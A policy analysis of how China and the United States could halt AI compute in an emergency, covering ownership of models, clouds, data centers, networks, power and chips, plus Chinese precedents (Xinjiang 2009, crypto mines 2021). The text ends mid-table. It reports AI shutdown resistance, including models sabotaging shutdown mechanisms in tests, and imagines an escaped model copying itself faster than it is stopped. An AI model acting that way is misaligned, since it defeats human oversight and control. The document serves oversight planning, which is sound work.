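# Shutting down AI compute in an emergency: state control in China and private ownership in the United States

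## What an emergency halt of AI compute involves and who owns the parts

AI systems run on compute, the chips and data centers that train them and produce their answers. An emergency halt means stopping a given set of that computing within hours or days because a responsible authority judges it dangerous. The usual reason for wanting one is loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. In China the state owns the telecom carriers and the electricity grid, and the Communist Party oversees private firms. In the United States private companies own the data centers, the networks and most of the power supply. Beijing may therefore be able to stop AI computing faster and more completely than Washington, depending on which part of the system someone has to switch off.

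Suppose a copy of a large AI model has left its developer's systems and is running on rented servers in two data centers, one in northern Virginia and one in Inner Mongolia. It directs a program that browses the web, writes code and opens accounts. The developer's engineers can no longer instruct it. Investigators have traced the servers, and the US and Chinese governments both want the model stopped the same day.

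### Where someone could stop it

There are at least six places to act:

- At the model service, through which a developer answers customers' requests, the developer can refuse all further requests; every business that relies on the model then loses it, while a copy on somebody else's servers carries on.
- At the cloud account, the company renting out the servers can suspend one customer, which stops that customer's legitimate work too and leaves the program free to start again under another name.
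- At the building, the operator can shut down a rack, a hall or the whole site, and in the last case every other tenant stops as well.
- At the network link, a carrier (a telecom network operator) can cut the site off from the outside world, along with everyone else who uses the line, though the servers inside keep computing.
- At the electricity supply, a utility can cut power to the site and perhaps to its neighbors, but the machines stop only when the batteries and backup generators do.
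- At the chips, a manufacturer or regulator could refuse to renew a digital license that the processors need in order to keep working, which would also stop any harmless job on the same processors; this remains a proposal.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives a similar list and distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the separate program that acts on that output by, for example, sending an email or placing an order. The two ordinarily run on servers that different firms operate. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to other programs, while stopping the model may not prevent the program from carrying out instructions it has already received. But the program is conventional software, so revoking a password or cutting a connection works on it whatever the model produces.

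A government therefore needs to know who can carry out a shutdown. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 piece from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level and can execute a shutdown order. This may not be the company that developed or owns the technology. They also point out that each level allows both narrow and broad measures. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data center can have one chip disabled or all its power cut. Before giving an order, officials would have to work out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

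### Who owns each level

The table gives typical owners. "Private" here includes companies with shares on a stock exchange.

| Level | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | Mostly private developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance | Private developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Cloud account | Private firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei; the state-owned carriers' own clouds | Private firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
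| Building | Private cloud companies, state-owned carriers, private landlords such as GDS, some local-government companies | Private cloud companies and private landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty |
| Network link | State-owned China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | Private carriers such as AT&T, Verizon and Lumen; large cloud companies' own fiber |
| Electricity | State-owned grid companies, chiefly State Grid and China Southern Power Grid; mostly state-owned generators | Mostly investor-owned utilities; also federal, city and cooperative suppliers; on-site plants |
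| Chips | Usually whoever owns the servers; Nvidia and Huawei are major designers | Usually whoever owns the servers; Nvidia, Google and Amazon are major designers |

The landlords in the third row sell colocation, meaning space, power and cooling in their building for another company's servers. They control the site but do not normally control the software that a tenant runs there.

So both countries have a mix of public and private owners, rather than state ownership in China and private ownership in the United States. China's largest AI developers and cloud providers are private companies. In the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, generates power for much of the Southeast, and xAI's data center in Memphis has drawn grid power from a city utility that buys from the TVA. In northern Virginia, some data centers buy power from the investor-owned Dominion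 Energy and others from a customer-owned cooperative.

As the table shows, Chinese state ownership is most complete at the network link and the electricity supply, where shutdowns are least selective. Private firms in both countries hold most of the precise controls, such as those over one model or one customer's account. A grid company can cut power to a data center in Inner Mongolia without Alibaba's permission. But the Chinese government, much like the US government, would need the cloud operator's staff to stop a single account and leave the rest running. The exception is where a state carrier runs the cloud itself, because one organization then controls the account, the building and the network link. Governments can also control private firms without owning them, through legal orders or informal pressure.

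### Ordering a halt, carrying it out and proving it

A halt raises three separate questions: whether the government can order it, whether people will carry out the order everywhere it has to reach, and whether an outsider, such as the other government, can tell that they did. A country may do well on one and badly on another.

Laws written specifically for AI are a weak basis for a shutdown order. Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious. He found no American AI-specific instrument that gives an official the power to halt a running system. None of the forty covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed system runs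 on. But his survey leaves out laws written mainly for other purposes, and in an emergency a government would probably use its powers under those laws over electricity, telecommunications or exports.

Carrying out the order is a separate problem because several firms may have to act at once. Perez cites as a precedent the Conficker worm, a self-spreading program that began infecting computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that administer web addresses worked together as volunteers to contain it. One participant recalled that the group could not force members to do anything, because they would quit. A state that owns the carriers has an advantage here, at least within its borders.

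The person who receives a shutdown order may also doubt that it is real. A night-shift manager who gets a call to shut down a data center has good reason to suspect a hoax, and checking takes time. But skipping the check is dangerous. Perez cites an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little supervision) that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a global halt to frontier AI development. It lists practical questions that are still open, including who stands in the chain of command, how many false alarms are tolerable, whether a given data center has more than one independent means of shutdown, and how to keep hackers or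 a misaligned AI from using the off switch themselves.

In the scenario, each country needs proof that the other has halted, because it remains exposed to the copy on the other's territory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of various monitoring methods. It finds no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or periodically inspecting data centers, but an inspection needs the host's consent and a team on site, which would be hard to arrange within hours. Chips that securely report their own location get the lowest rating, which is for methods that have no working prototype or whose important parts are still undefined. To check that a chip factory has closed, the paper suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring. These might also show that an entire data center had shut down, but not that one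 cloud account had been suspended. The least damaging halt, suspending a single account, is therefore the hardest to prove to a foreign government. State ownership of the carriers does not make the proof easier, and might make it harder if the other government suspects that the state can quietly reconnect whatever it has cut.

### The limits of any shutdown

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for "just switch it off" to work: people must identify the danger in time, it must sit in components they can reach, and interrupting it must not create a greater hazard. The scenario above assumes the second condition, since investigators already know which servers to stop. In a real incident, that knowledge might be the hardest thing to get.

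Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address. If the system has spread to a few data centers that are easy to find, they consider shutting those down technically fairly straightforward. Stopping it would be harder if many copies were running on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. For that case they propose research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, or attacking the infected machines with pervasive cyber weapons, though they do not know whether any of these would work.

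Speed also limits an emergency halt, because a model can be copied quickly. Its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, are stored as a file, and a one-terabyte file crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second link in about thirteen minutes. Running a copy of a large model then requires several expensive processors and an account to rent them with. This is why Barnett and colleagues want cloud providers, online financial services and freelance-work platforms to verify who their customers are.

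Delay matters because copies can multiply faster than the authorities stop them. Suppose each running copy sets up a new one every *t* hours, and the authorities need *T* hours to find and stop each copy. Each copy then leaves about *T*/*t* successors before it is stopped. The number of copies shrinks if *T* is smaller than *t* and grows if *T* is larger, even though the authorities eventually stop every copy they find. For example, a copy that sets up a new one every six hours and takes a day to stop leaves four successors.

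Stopping all the copies at the same moment avoids this race, but it requires a complete list of their locations, and the owners must act together. In the scenario, if the Virginia servers stop six hours before those in Inner Mongolia, the second copy has six hours to rent replacements, possibly in a third country.

A successful halt can also be temporary. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops the incident, from neutralization, which removes the threat before anyone restores service. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and these could restart once power and networks return. Logs would help investigators look for these copies, but Perez notes that an abrupt power cut may corrupt the logs. A shutdown also doesn't reverse the messages the system has already sent, the payments it has made or the records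 it has altered.

The halt itself also does damage. Gruetzemacher sorts responses to a hostile system into three classes by severity. The mildest isolates particular systems, the next cuts networks and denies access to compute, and the most severe shuts down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent existential harm. A wide power cut would endanger people on life-support equipment, among others, so officials would hesitate and would first want to be very sure they had diagnosed the threat correctly.

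It is uncertain how strongly a capable model would resist a shutdown. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of more ordinary situations, models resisted about 16 percent of the time. These artificial tests don't show how often models would resist in real use, but the results are reason enough to put the off switch where the model cannot reach it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were already building emergency brakes, and that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

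### Knowing what has happened

Finding the cause of an emergency may take longer than shutting down the compute. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.

The research organization RAND has tested how such uncertainty affects a government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players acted as senior US national security officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have occurred around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out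 the attacks and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The most useful result came from the first turn, where the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilize against a country and ask for its help with the same emergency in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first hours could lose the Chinese cooperation that a two-country halt needs.

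Players in every run also doubted that the United States could shut down computer-controlled machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first, and they expected to depend on the companies that build and operate the equipment. In one run, they added that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use to coordinate.

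These are the participants' opinions. The exercise did not test a real shutdown, and its designers deliberately built the story around loss of control. The groups were also small and uneven. One had a single government staff member and eleven analysts, while two others each had three current or former senior officials. Still, the attribution problem came up in all four groups. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, later used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In their story, criminals exploit a fictional government-backed model, so the exercise bears more on misuse than on a system that nobody controls.

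The American players found a few steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating any data center that the attacker might have compromised.

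## China's state-owned carriers and the national computing network

Officials would call the state-owned carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to cut a Chinese data center off from the outside world. The carriers run most of the country's telephone and broadband networks, and they now also rent out AI chips and build data centers for other firms, so they are an obvious place for Beijing to start an emergency halt. But they account for only about an eighth of China's AI computing capacity, and most of the capacity they could stop belongs to others.

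### Who owns the carriers and picks their leaders

Each carrier has a parent group owned by the central government, with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission acting as the shareholder. The parent controls a publicly traded company, whose outside shareholders receive dividends but cannot outvote the state. According to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the parent holds about 69 percent of the listed company and public investors hold the rest. China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) describes a longer chain of holding companies, one of them listed in Shanghai, with a state-owned group at the top.

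The Communist Party's central leadership, working through its Organization Department, appoints the chairs and general managers of about fifty state companies, including the carriers. These posts carry the rank of vice minister, and the chair normally also heads the company's Party group, which considers major decisions before the board does. The Party can also move executives between competitors. On one day in November 2004, it sent Unicom's chairman to run China Mobile, a China Mobile vice president to run China Telecom, and a China Telecom vice president to run Unicom. Because their next jobs depend on the Party, executives have little reason to argue about an order to disconnect a customer.

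China Mobile has 457,000 employees and works through separate subsidiaries in 31 provinces and regions, so a shutdown order from Beijing would normally pass through a provincial company before reaching the technician who would carry it out.

### What the carrier clouds sell

A carrier cloud is cloud computing that a telecom carrier sells from its own or leased data centers. Customers can rent space for their own servers, rent the carrier's processors, or pay to use an AI model that the carrier hosts. Carriers now sell model use somewhat like a phone plan. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes nationwide packages of tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also describes a service that offers 142 large models. China Unicom has a "Token Supermarket" and a platform with more than 200 models.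 A carrier can therefore withdraw one model that it hosts while leaving the others running, as a private cloud company can.

The carriers' cloud businesses are large. China Telecom's cloud brought in 61.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, almost a quarter of the company's revenue. China Mobile cites market research that put it among the country's top three public cloud providers for the first time in the second half of 2025.

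Still, China Mobile earns more revenue from housing customers' machines (colocation) than from renting out AI chips. In the first half of 2026 it earned 19.0 billion yuan from data centers, a business that is largely colocation, and 5.3 billion yuan from "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for computing on specialized AI processors. Intelligent computing revenue had more than doubled in a year, so the balance could change, but revenue from AI-ready buildings grew faster, to almost six times its level a year earlier.

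### The eight national computing hubs

Much of this building is happening in eight regions that the government has designated as national computing hubs. Four are near the big cities: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which have cheaper land and power. Under a policy called "East Data, West Computing", companies in the crowded east are supposed to send work to machines in the west. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched the wider plan for a single computing network in 2021, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS.

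A hub is a region, usually with one or two designated clusters of data centers inside it, so no single company runs one. But the hubs narrow the search for China's AI computing capacity. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) reported that the hubs held more than 80 percent of that capacity at the end of March 2026. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when the government approved it as a hub site in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second), and officials expected it to pass 200 by the end of 2026.

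Twenty of China's thirty leading private computing companies had set up alongside the state-owned carriers in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Shutting down the hub would therefore mean dealing with many owners, even though the sites are close together.

The carriers build the lines between the hubs. China Mobile's *中国移动有限公司 2025 年可持续发展报告*, its sustainability report for 2025, describes a fiber backbone that reaches all eight hubs and at least 135 cities. China Unicom has built its own fast network between hubs, and China Telecom has a new national backbone. Across all operators, the industry ministry counts more than 70 high-speed links built around the hubs in two years. These links let a customer in Shanghai use processors in Ningxia without noticing the distance. In an emergency, they would also make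 it easier for a rogue program with a working account to move to another region. Cutting off a hub would require finding every line that leads out of it.

The hubs' power supply is also becoming less uniform. In Zhongwei, Ningxia, a 500-megawatt solar station supplies a data center over dedicated lines that bypass the main grid, with wind power filling the gaps. Cutting off power from the public grid might not black out such a site, so the solar station's operator would have to disconnect it as well. In Zhongwei the operator is China Datang, a state-owned power company, so Beijing would have to contact one more state company.

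### The carriers' share of capacity

The carriers publish their computing capacity and the industry ministry publishes the national total, so the carriers' share can be estimated. For March, Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* gives the carriers' figures, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the national figure. For June, the carriers' figures are in their half-year reports, and the national figure is in CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026).

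| AI computing capacity, in EFLOPS | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 |
| China Telecom | 91 | 118.8 |
| China Unicom | 45 | 45 |
| Three carriers together | 228.5 | 276.5 |
| China as a whole | 1,882 | 2,185 |
| Carriers' share | 12.1% | 12.7% |

The share is a rough estimate, mainly because the carriers count machines they don't own. China Mobile includes capacity it rents from others. China Telecom's 118.8 EFLOPS covers everything it owns or can reach through its scheduling platform, but it owns only 70.8 EFLOPS. Counting only what China Telecom owns lowers the three carriers' share to about 10.5 percent, and excluding China Mobile's rented machines would lower it further. Some machines may also be counted twice, if one carrier's total includes another's machines.

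The figures may also be in different units. Most AI processors can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. China Mobile states that it counts 16-bit operations, but the ministry doesn't state the precision used for its total. A mismatch could change the share substantially in either direction. China Unicom's figure also barely changed between March and June, perhaps only because the company reports a round number and rarely updates it.

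0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, on an unofficial website, gives a later national total of 2,450 EFLOPS for July 2026, which it attributes to the National Data Administration. It says that 1,450 EFLOPS of this has been connected. (A PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS.) If the total is right, the carriers' June capacity would be about 11 percent of it. But China's capacity would also have grown 12 percent in a single month, so the agency and the ministry may be counting different things. The ministry's June figure is therefore safer to use.

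By any of these counts, most of China's AI chips are outside the carriers' clouds. If all three carriers switched off every AI processor they own or rent, about seven-eighths of the country's capacity would still be running.

### Seeing capacity, scheduling jobs and stopping them

China is also building systems to link all this computing together, whoever owns it. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported in September that the industry ministry had announced integrated monitoring of computing power nationwide. Public descriptions of these systems mostly concern seeing what capacity exists. Deciding where a job should run and stopping a job that is already running are each separate powers.

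The ministry's system is the China Computing Power Platform. In People's Daily Online's *中国、演算能力の統合管理・監視を実現* (2026), a Japanese-language report on the announcement, an engineer at the ministry's research academy says the platform connects to provincial platforms in 31 regions so that officials can see how much computing capacity the country has and how it is operating. The platform is also a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users. The report does not mention any power to stop a computing job. The monitoring may also be unfinished, because two weeks after the announcement China Daily described the platform as still "steadily connecting" the provincial ones.

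Pengcheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen, runs a separate test platform for monitoring and scheduling. In June it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72 percent of the national total, according to People's Daily. The National Data Administration was still preparing to deploy a full national version. MERICS had warned that infighting between agencies could fragment the computing network, and two overlapping national platforms under different agencies suggest that the risk was real.

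Monitoring would help officials in an emergency by giving them a list of large sites and some idea of how busy each one was. They could also check whether activity at a site had dropped after they ordered a halt. But People's Daily describes data on the location, workload and utilization of computing resources, and does not mention data on which model is running or which customer is paying. An escaped model would probably not stand out, because processors are normally busy. China Telecom puts the utilization of its AI computing at 94 percent.

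Scheduling gives an operator more control. The customer submits a job, and software sends it to a suitable machine. Each carrier has a system for this. China Telecom's, called Xirang, works with more than 20 types of chip and covers both the company's own machines and those that partners have connected to it. According to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026), a new "core node" of that network in Zhengzhou also schedules resources and has more than 100,000 AI processor cards. But a scheduler handles only the jobs submitted to it, so Xirang is not involved when Alibaba runs its own model on its own servers.

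| System | Seeing capacity | Scheduling jobs | Stopping jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Power Platform (industry ministry) | Nationwide, according to the ministry | Marketplace where customers can buy computing | No public mention |
| Pengcheng Laboratory's test platform | About 72 percent of capacity in June | In testing; national version still to come | No public mention |
| Supercomputing internet core node | Its own pool | Yes | No public mention |
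| The carriers' own platforms | Their own and connected machines | Yes | Presumably on their own machines |

The last entry is an inference. Any cloud company can cancel jobs on its own machines, and China Telecom writes of achieving "visibility, availability, and controllability" of computing power through Xirang, though it does not define "controllability". On the 48 EFLOPS that it can reach but does not own, China Telecom could presumably withdraw the jobs it had sent, but the owner's other work would continue.

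Adding a stop command to a scheduler would be a fairly small engineering task. Making private companies run all their jobs through the scheduler would be much harder, and Beijing has not decided who would be in charge of scheduling. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority at all still has to be worked out in practice.

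### The draft 2 trillion yuan plan

The carriers' share could grow. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, and that state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), summarizing the same reporting, adds that the plan would be funded largely with government debt, connect scattered facilities in one network by 2028, and require local suppliers to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. Bloomberg's anonymous sources cautioned that the plan was at an early stage and could change.

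The sum may be less new than it looked. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that in January 2025, when officials issued guidelines on data infrastructure, they projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also considers the sum small, at roughly $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the biggest American cloud companies were due to spend in 2026. The report that the carriers would run the sites matters more for an emergency halt, and it doesn't follow from the earlier projection.

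Nine days after the Bloomberg story, an NDRC spokesperson told a news conference that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, while the agency coordinated and gave policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). This public position gives the carriers no special role, but it does not rule out the draft plan. Chinese officials often describe state-led projects in market terms, and the carriers are listed companies that compete for customers.

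The carriers could hardly pay for such a program themselves. Based on Ning's spending figures, the three together spend roughly 75 billion yuan a year on computing, whereas the plan would need about 400 billion. The government would have to supply the difference or attract other investors, who might want to own the machines.

The industry ministry's new five-year plan aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, about 7,600 more than in June 2026, according to China Daily. The carriers would have roughly 1,240 EFLOPS by then if they kept their present share, and about 4,100, or 42 percent of the total, if they owned half of the added capacity. In that case, Beijing could stop a large part of the country's AI computing through three companies whose leaders it appoints, but it would still need the private clouds to stop the rest.

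### Landlords and network owners

Even at their present size, the carriers can affect far more computing than they own, because many of the machines in their buildings belong to customers. China Telecom reports nearly 8 gigawatts of data-center power capacity. Huawei's Ascend 910B processor performs roughly 0.3 PFLOPS and needs about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling. At that rate, China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS would take about 240,000 processors and a quarter of a gigawatt, or 3 percent of its capacity. The rest is for ordinary servers, telecom equipment, customers' machines and halls that are not yet full. China Unicom has more than 1.15 million standard server cabinets, equivalent to about 2.9 gigawatts, with roughly three-quarters in use.

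A carrier that rents out a data hall can shut down the whole hall but cannot single out one program running inside it. If a private cloud company rents a hall from China Telecom and one of its thousands of customers is running an escaped model there, China Telecom must either cut off all of those customers or ask the cloud company to find the one running the model.

The carriers' networks also give them power over private data centers, which need those networks to reach customers. Alibaba, for example, can own a data center's building, servers and software and still need a carrier's line. Chinese telecom rules require the state to hold at least 51 percent of any company that provides basic services such as backbone networks. China also has a fourth state company, China Broadnet, and some academic networks, but a commercial data center will usually depend on at least one of the big three.

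A large site often buys lines from several carriers so that it stays online if one fails, which means that all of them would have to cut it off to disconnect it. Disconnecting the site would stop an escaped model from sending instructions to the outside world or copying itself elsewhere, which may be the most urgent goal, but someone would still have to go in and switch the model off.

### The Xinjiang shutdown of 2009 and 2010

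The carriers have shown that they will cut off a whole region on government orders. On July 5, 2009, ethnic riots broke out in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, a northwestern region that then had more than 20 million inhabitants. The official death toll was 197. The authorities began cutting internet access in the city that night and soon extended the cut to the whole region. They also blocked text messages and international calls.

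Li Zhi, the Communist Party secretary of Urumqi, confirmed on July 7 that the authorities had cut internet connections in parts of the city to end the riot quickly and keep violence from spreading. The regional government later announced the steps in restoring service. It is less clear how much of the decision Beijing made itself and how much it approved after local leaders had acted. The carriers competed for customers in Xinjiang, but none kept its customers online.

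During the shutdown, people in Xinjiang could still make domestic phone calls and open a limited set of local websites, including the regional government's, over what amounted to a private network for the region. Officials also set up a press center with internet access in an Urumqi hotel for visiting journalists. The carriers could therefore make exceptions for particular places and websites while the rest of the region was offline. Some business owners traveled to neighboring Gansu province to read their email.

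The authorities restored service slowly, starting in late December 2009 with access to two state-run news sites. Text messages and international calls returned in January 2010, with a daily limit on messages at first, and a few dozen more websites became partly available in February. Full internet access returned on May 14, 2010, a little over ten months after the riots.

This is good evidence that the carriers could carry out an emergency halt quickly and sustain it. They acted within about a day and kept the restrictions in place for months, at great cost to local businesses. Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has given the procedure a clearer legal basis. It allows temporary limits on communications in a particular area during a serious public-security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. A provincial leader would now need that approval, which might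 add hours.

The 2009 internet shutdown in Xinjiang is weaker evidence that the carriers could contain an AI system. The authorities wanted to stop people from communicating and did not need to stop any computers. Servers in Xinjiang kept running and could still exchange data over the regional network, so a program that had already spread across several local data centers might have kept working. The rest of the country could also manage without online access to Xinjiang. Cutting off Inner Mongolia today would interrupt services for companies in Beijing and elsewhere that run their software there, and officials would face pressure to reconnect it within hours.

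## China's closure of cryptocurrency mines in 2021

In the summer of 2021, Chinese officials ordered power companies to disconnect Bitcoin mines that did almost half of the world's mining. This is the closest case to a physical shutdown of private computing across China, whereas the carriers' shutdown in Xinjiang left the region's computers running. The grid companies switched off the mines they knew about within days, but many mines stayed hidden or started up again.

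A Bitcoin mine is a building full of specialized computers that guess numbers. The first computer anywhere to find a number that satisfies Bitcoin's rules adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns its owner new bitcoins. The hashrate, the number of guesses per second, measures how much mining is taking place. Its usual unit is exahashes per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

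Electricity is the main running cost of mining, so miners go where it is cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that Chinese miners moved their machines each rainy season from Xinjiang, which ran mainly on coal, to Sichuan for its hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent to 61 percent over the season.

### From Beijing's signal to the local orders

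| Date in 2021 | Who acted | What they announced | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Inner Mongolia's planning agency | Draft plan to close all mines and allow no new ones | End of April |
| May 21 | Financial committee of the State Council | Call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" | None |
| May 25 | Inner Mongolia's planning agency | Draft penalties for mining | Comments by June 1 |
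| June 9 | Changji prefecture, Xinjiang | Closure of the mines in the Zhundong industrial park | 2 p.m. on June 9 |
| June 9 | Qinghai province | Closure of all mines, no new approvals | None reported |
| June 18 | Sichuan province | Power cut for 26 listed mines, search for others | June 20 for the 26; June 25 for a report on the search |
| September 24 | National planning agency (NDRC) and ten other bodies | Nationwide ban on new mines, phasing out of existing ones | Set locally |

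The central government's signal on May 21 was a single clause in the record of a committee meeting chaired by Vice Premier Liu He. The State Council's account, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), lists the clause among general remarks on monetary policy, small banks and the exchange rate. The committee gave no date and did not say who should do what.

Inner Mongolia responded quickly because it had begun acting against mining earlier. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* reported that officials there had sent suspension notices to 21 companies from 2019 onward to meet energy targets. The region's draft energy plan from February 2021 set the end-of-April deadline. Four days after Liu He's meeting, the planning agency proposed penalties. Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) reported that one of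 them was revoking the telecom license of any internet company that mined cryptocurrency.

Sichuan took four weeks to order its cryptocurrency mines to close. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reported that many miners had expected the province to be lenient because its hydropower made their emissions lower. The day before the provincial order, the city of Ya'an promised to get rid of its mines within a year.

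People also had trouble telling real orders from fake ones. Fortune (2021) reported that two cryptocurrency news sites retracted stories about a ban in Yunnan province after deciding that they were based on a notice that was probably forged. A few days later, the genuine Sichuan order spread online, and the province's energy bureau, which had helped issue it, told Caixin that it was still checking whether the document was authentic.

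### How the grid companies found and disconnected the mines

Sichuan's officials started with what the power companies knew about their customers. Earlier in June, the energy bureau called in the state-owned power companies and asked how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the hydropower business, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining farms*. The order of June 18 listed 26 of these mines. State Grid's Sichuan branch had to close them by that Sunday while the provincial planning agency tracked electricity use and reported daily, according to Ye and Feng's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. Power suppliers also had to check their other customers and immediately cut off any mines they found.

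The order took effect quickly. Mining pools are groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. By the evening of June 19, three of the five largest pools had lost 10 to 22 percent of their hashrate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown order* (2021). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* reported that many mines in Sichuan had closed by the June 20 deadline.

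Most of the 26 mines had cooperated with the government. Sichuan had set up industrial parks to use surplus hydropower in the rainy season, and these miners had registered with local officials and paid a premium for a steady supply. Their cooperation probably made them the first to be listed for closure. Owners of AI data centers might be reluctant to connect to a national monitoring platform for the same reason.

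Many other mines in Sichuan and Yunnan bought electricity directly from small private power plants. State Grid did not deliver this power, so it had no record of the mines' use and could not switch them off. According to China Justice Observer, the national notice in September tried to stop these sales by forbidding generators, "especially small hydropower enterprises", to supply mines through the grid or special lines. Shine's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'* reported that the authorities also planned to analyze grid data for abnormal electricity use and inspect large users on site.

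By October, investigators were finding mines at state bodies. In Jiangsu province, about a fifth of some 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining belonged to public institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Neighboring Zhejiang had begun a similar search of government offices, Party bodies, state companies and universities. The Block reported that some miners had also switched to small sites and private homes, where they used graphics processors to mine other currencies. Such sites draw too little power to stand out, and graphics processors can also run AI models.

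Local officials had reasons not to search thoroughly for mines. Mining had brought revenue to remote areas, as Fortune noted, and an official who reported a mine late also had to admit missing it earlier. In November 2021, the NDRC again pressed local governments to act, particularly against state-owned entities. That month, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day, according to Forkast. In June 2022, a year after the Sichuan order, Shanghai's city government was still collecting signed no-mining pledges from data-center operators.

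### How much mining stopped

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge.

| Share of the world's Bitcoin mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

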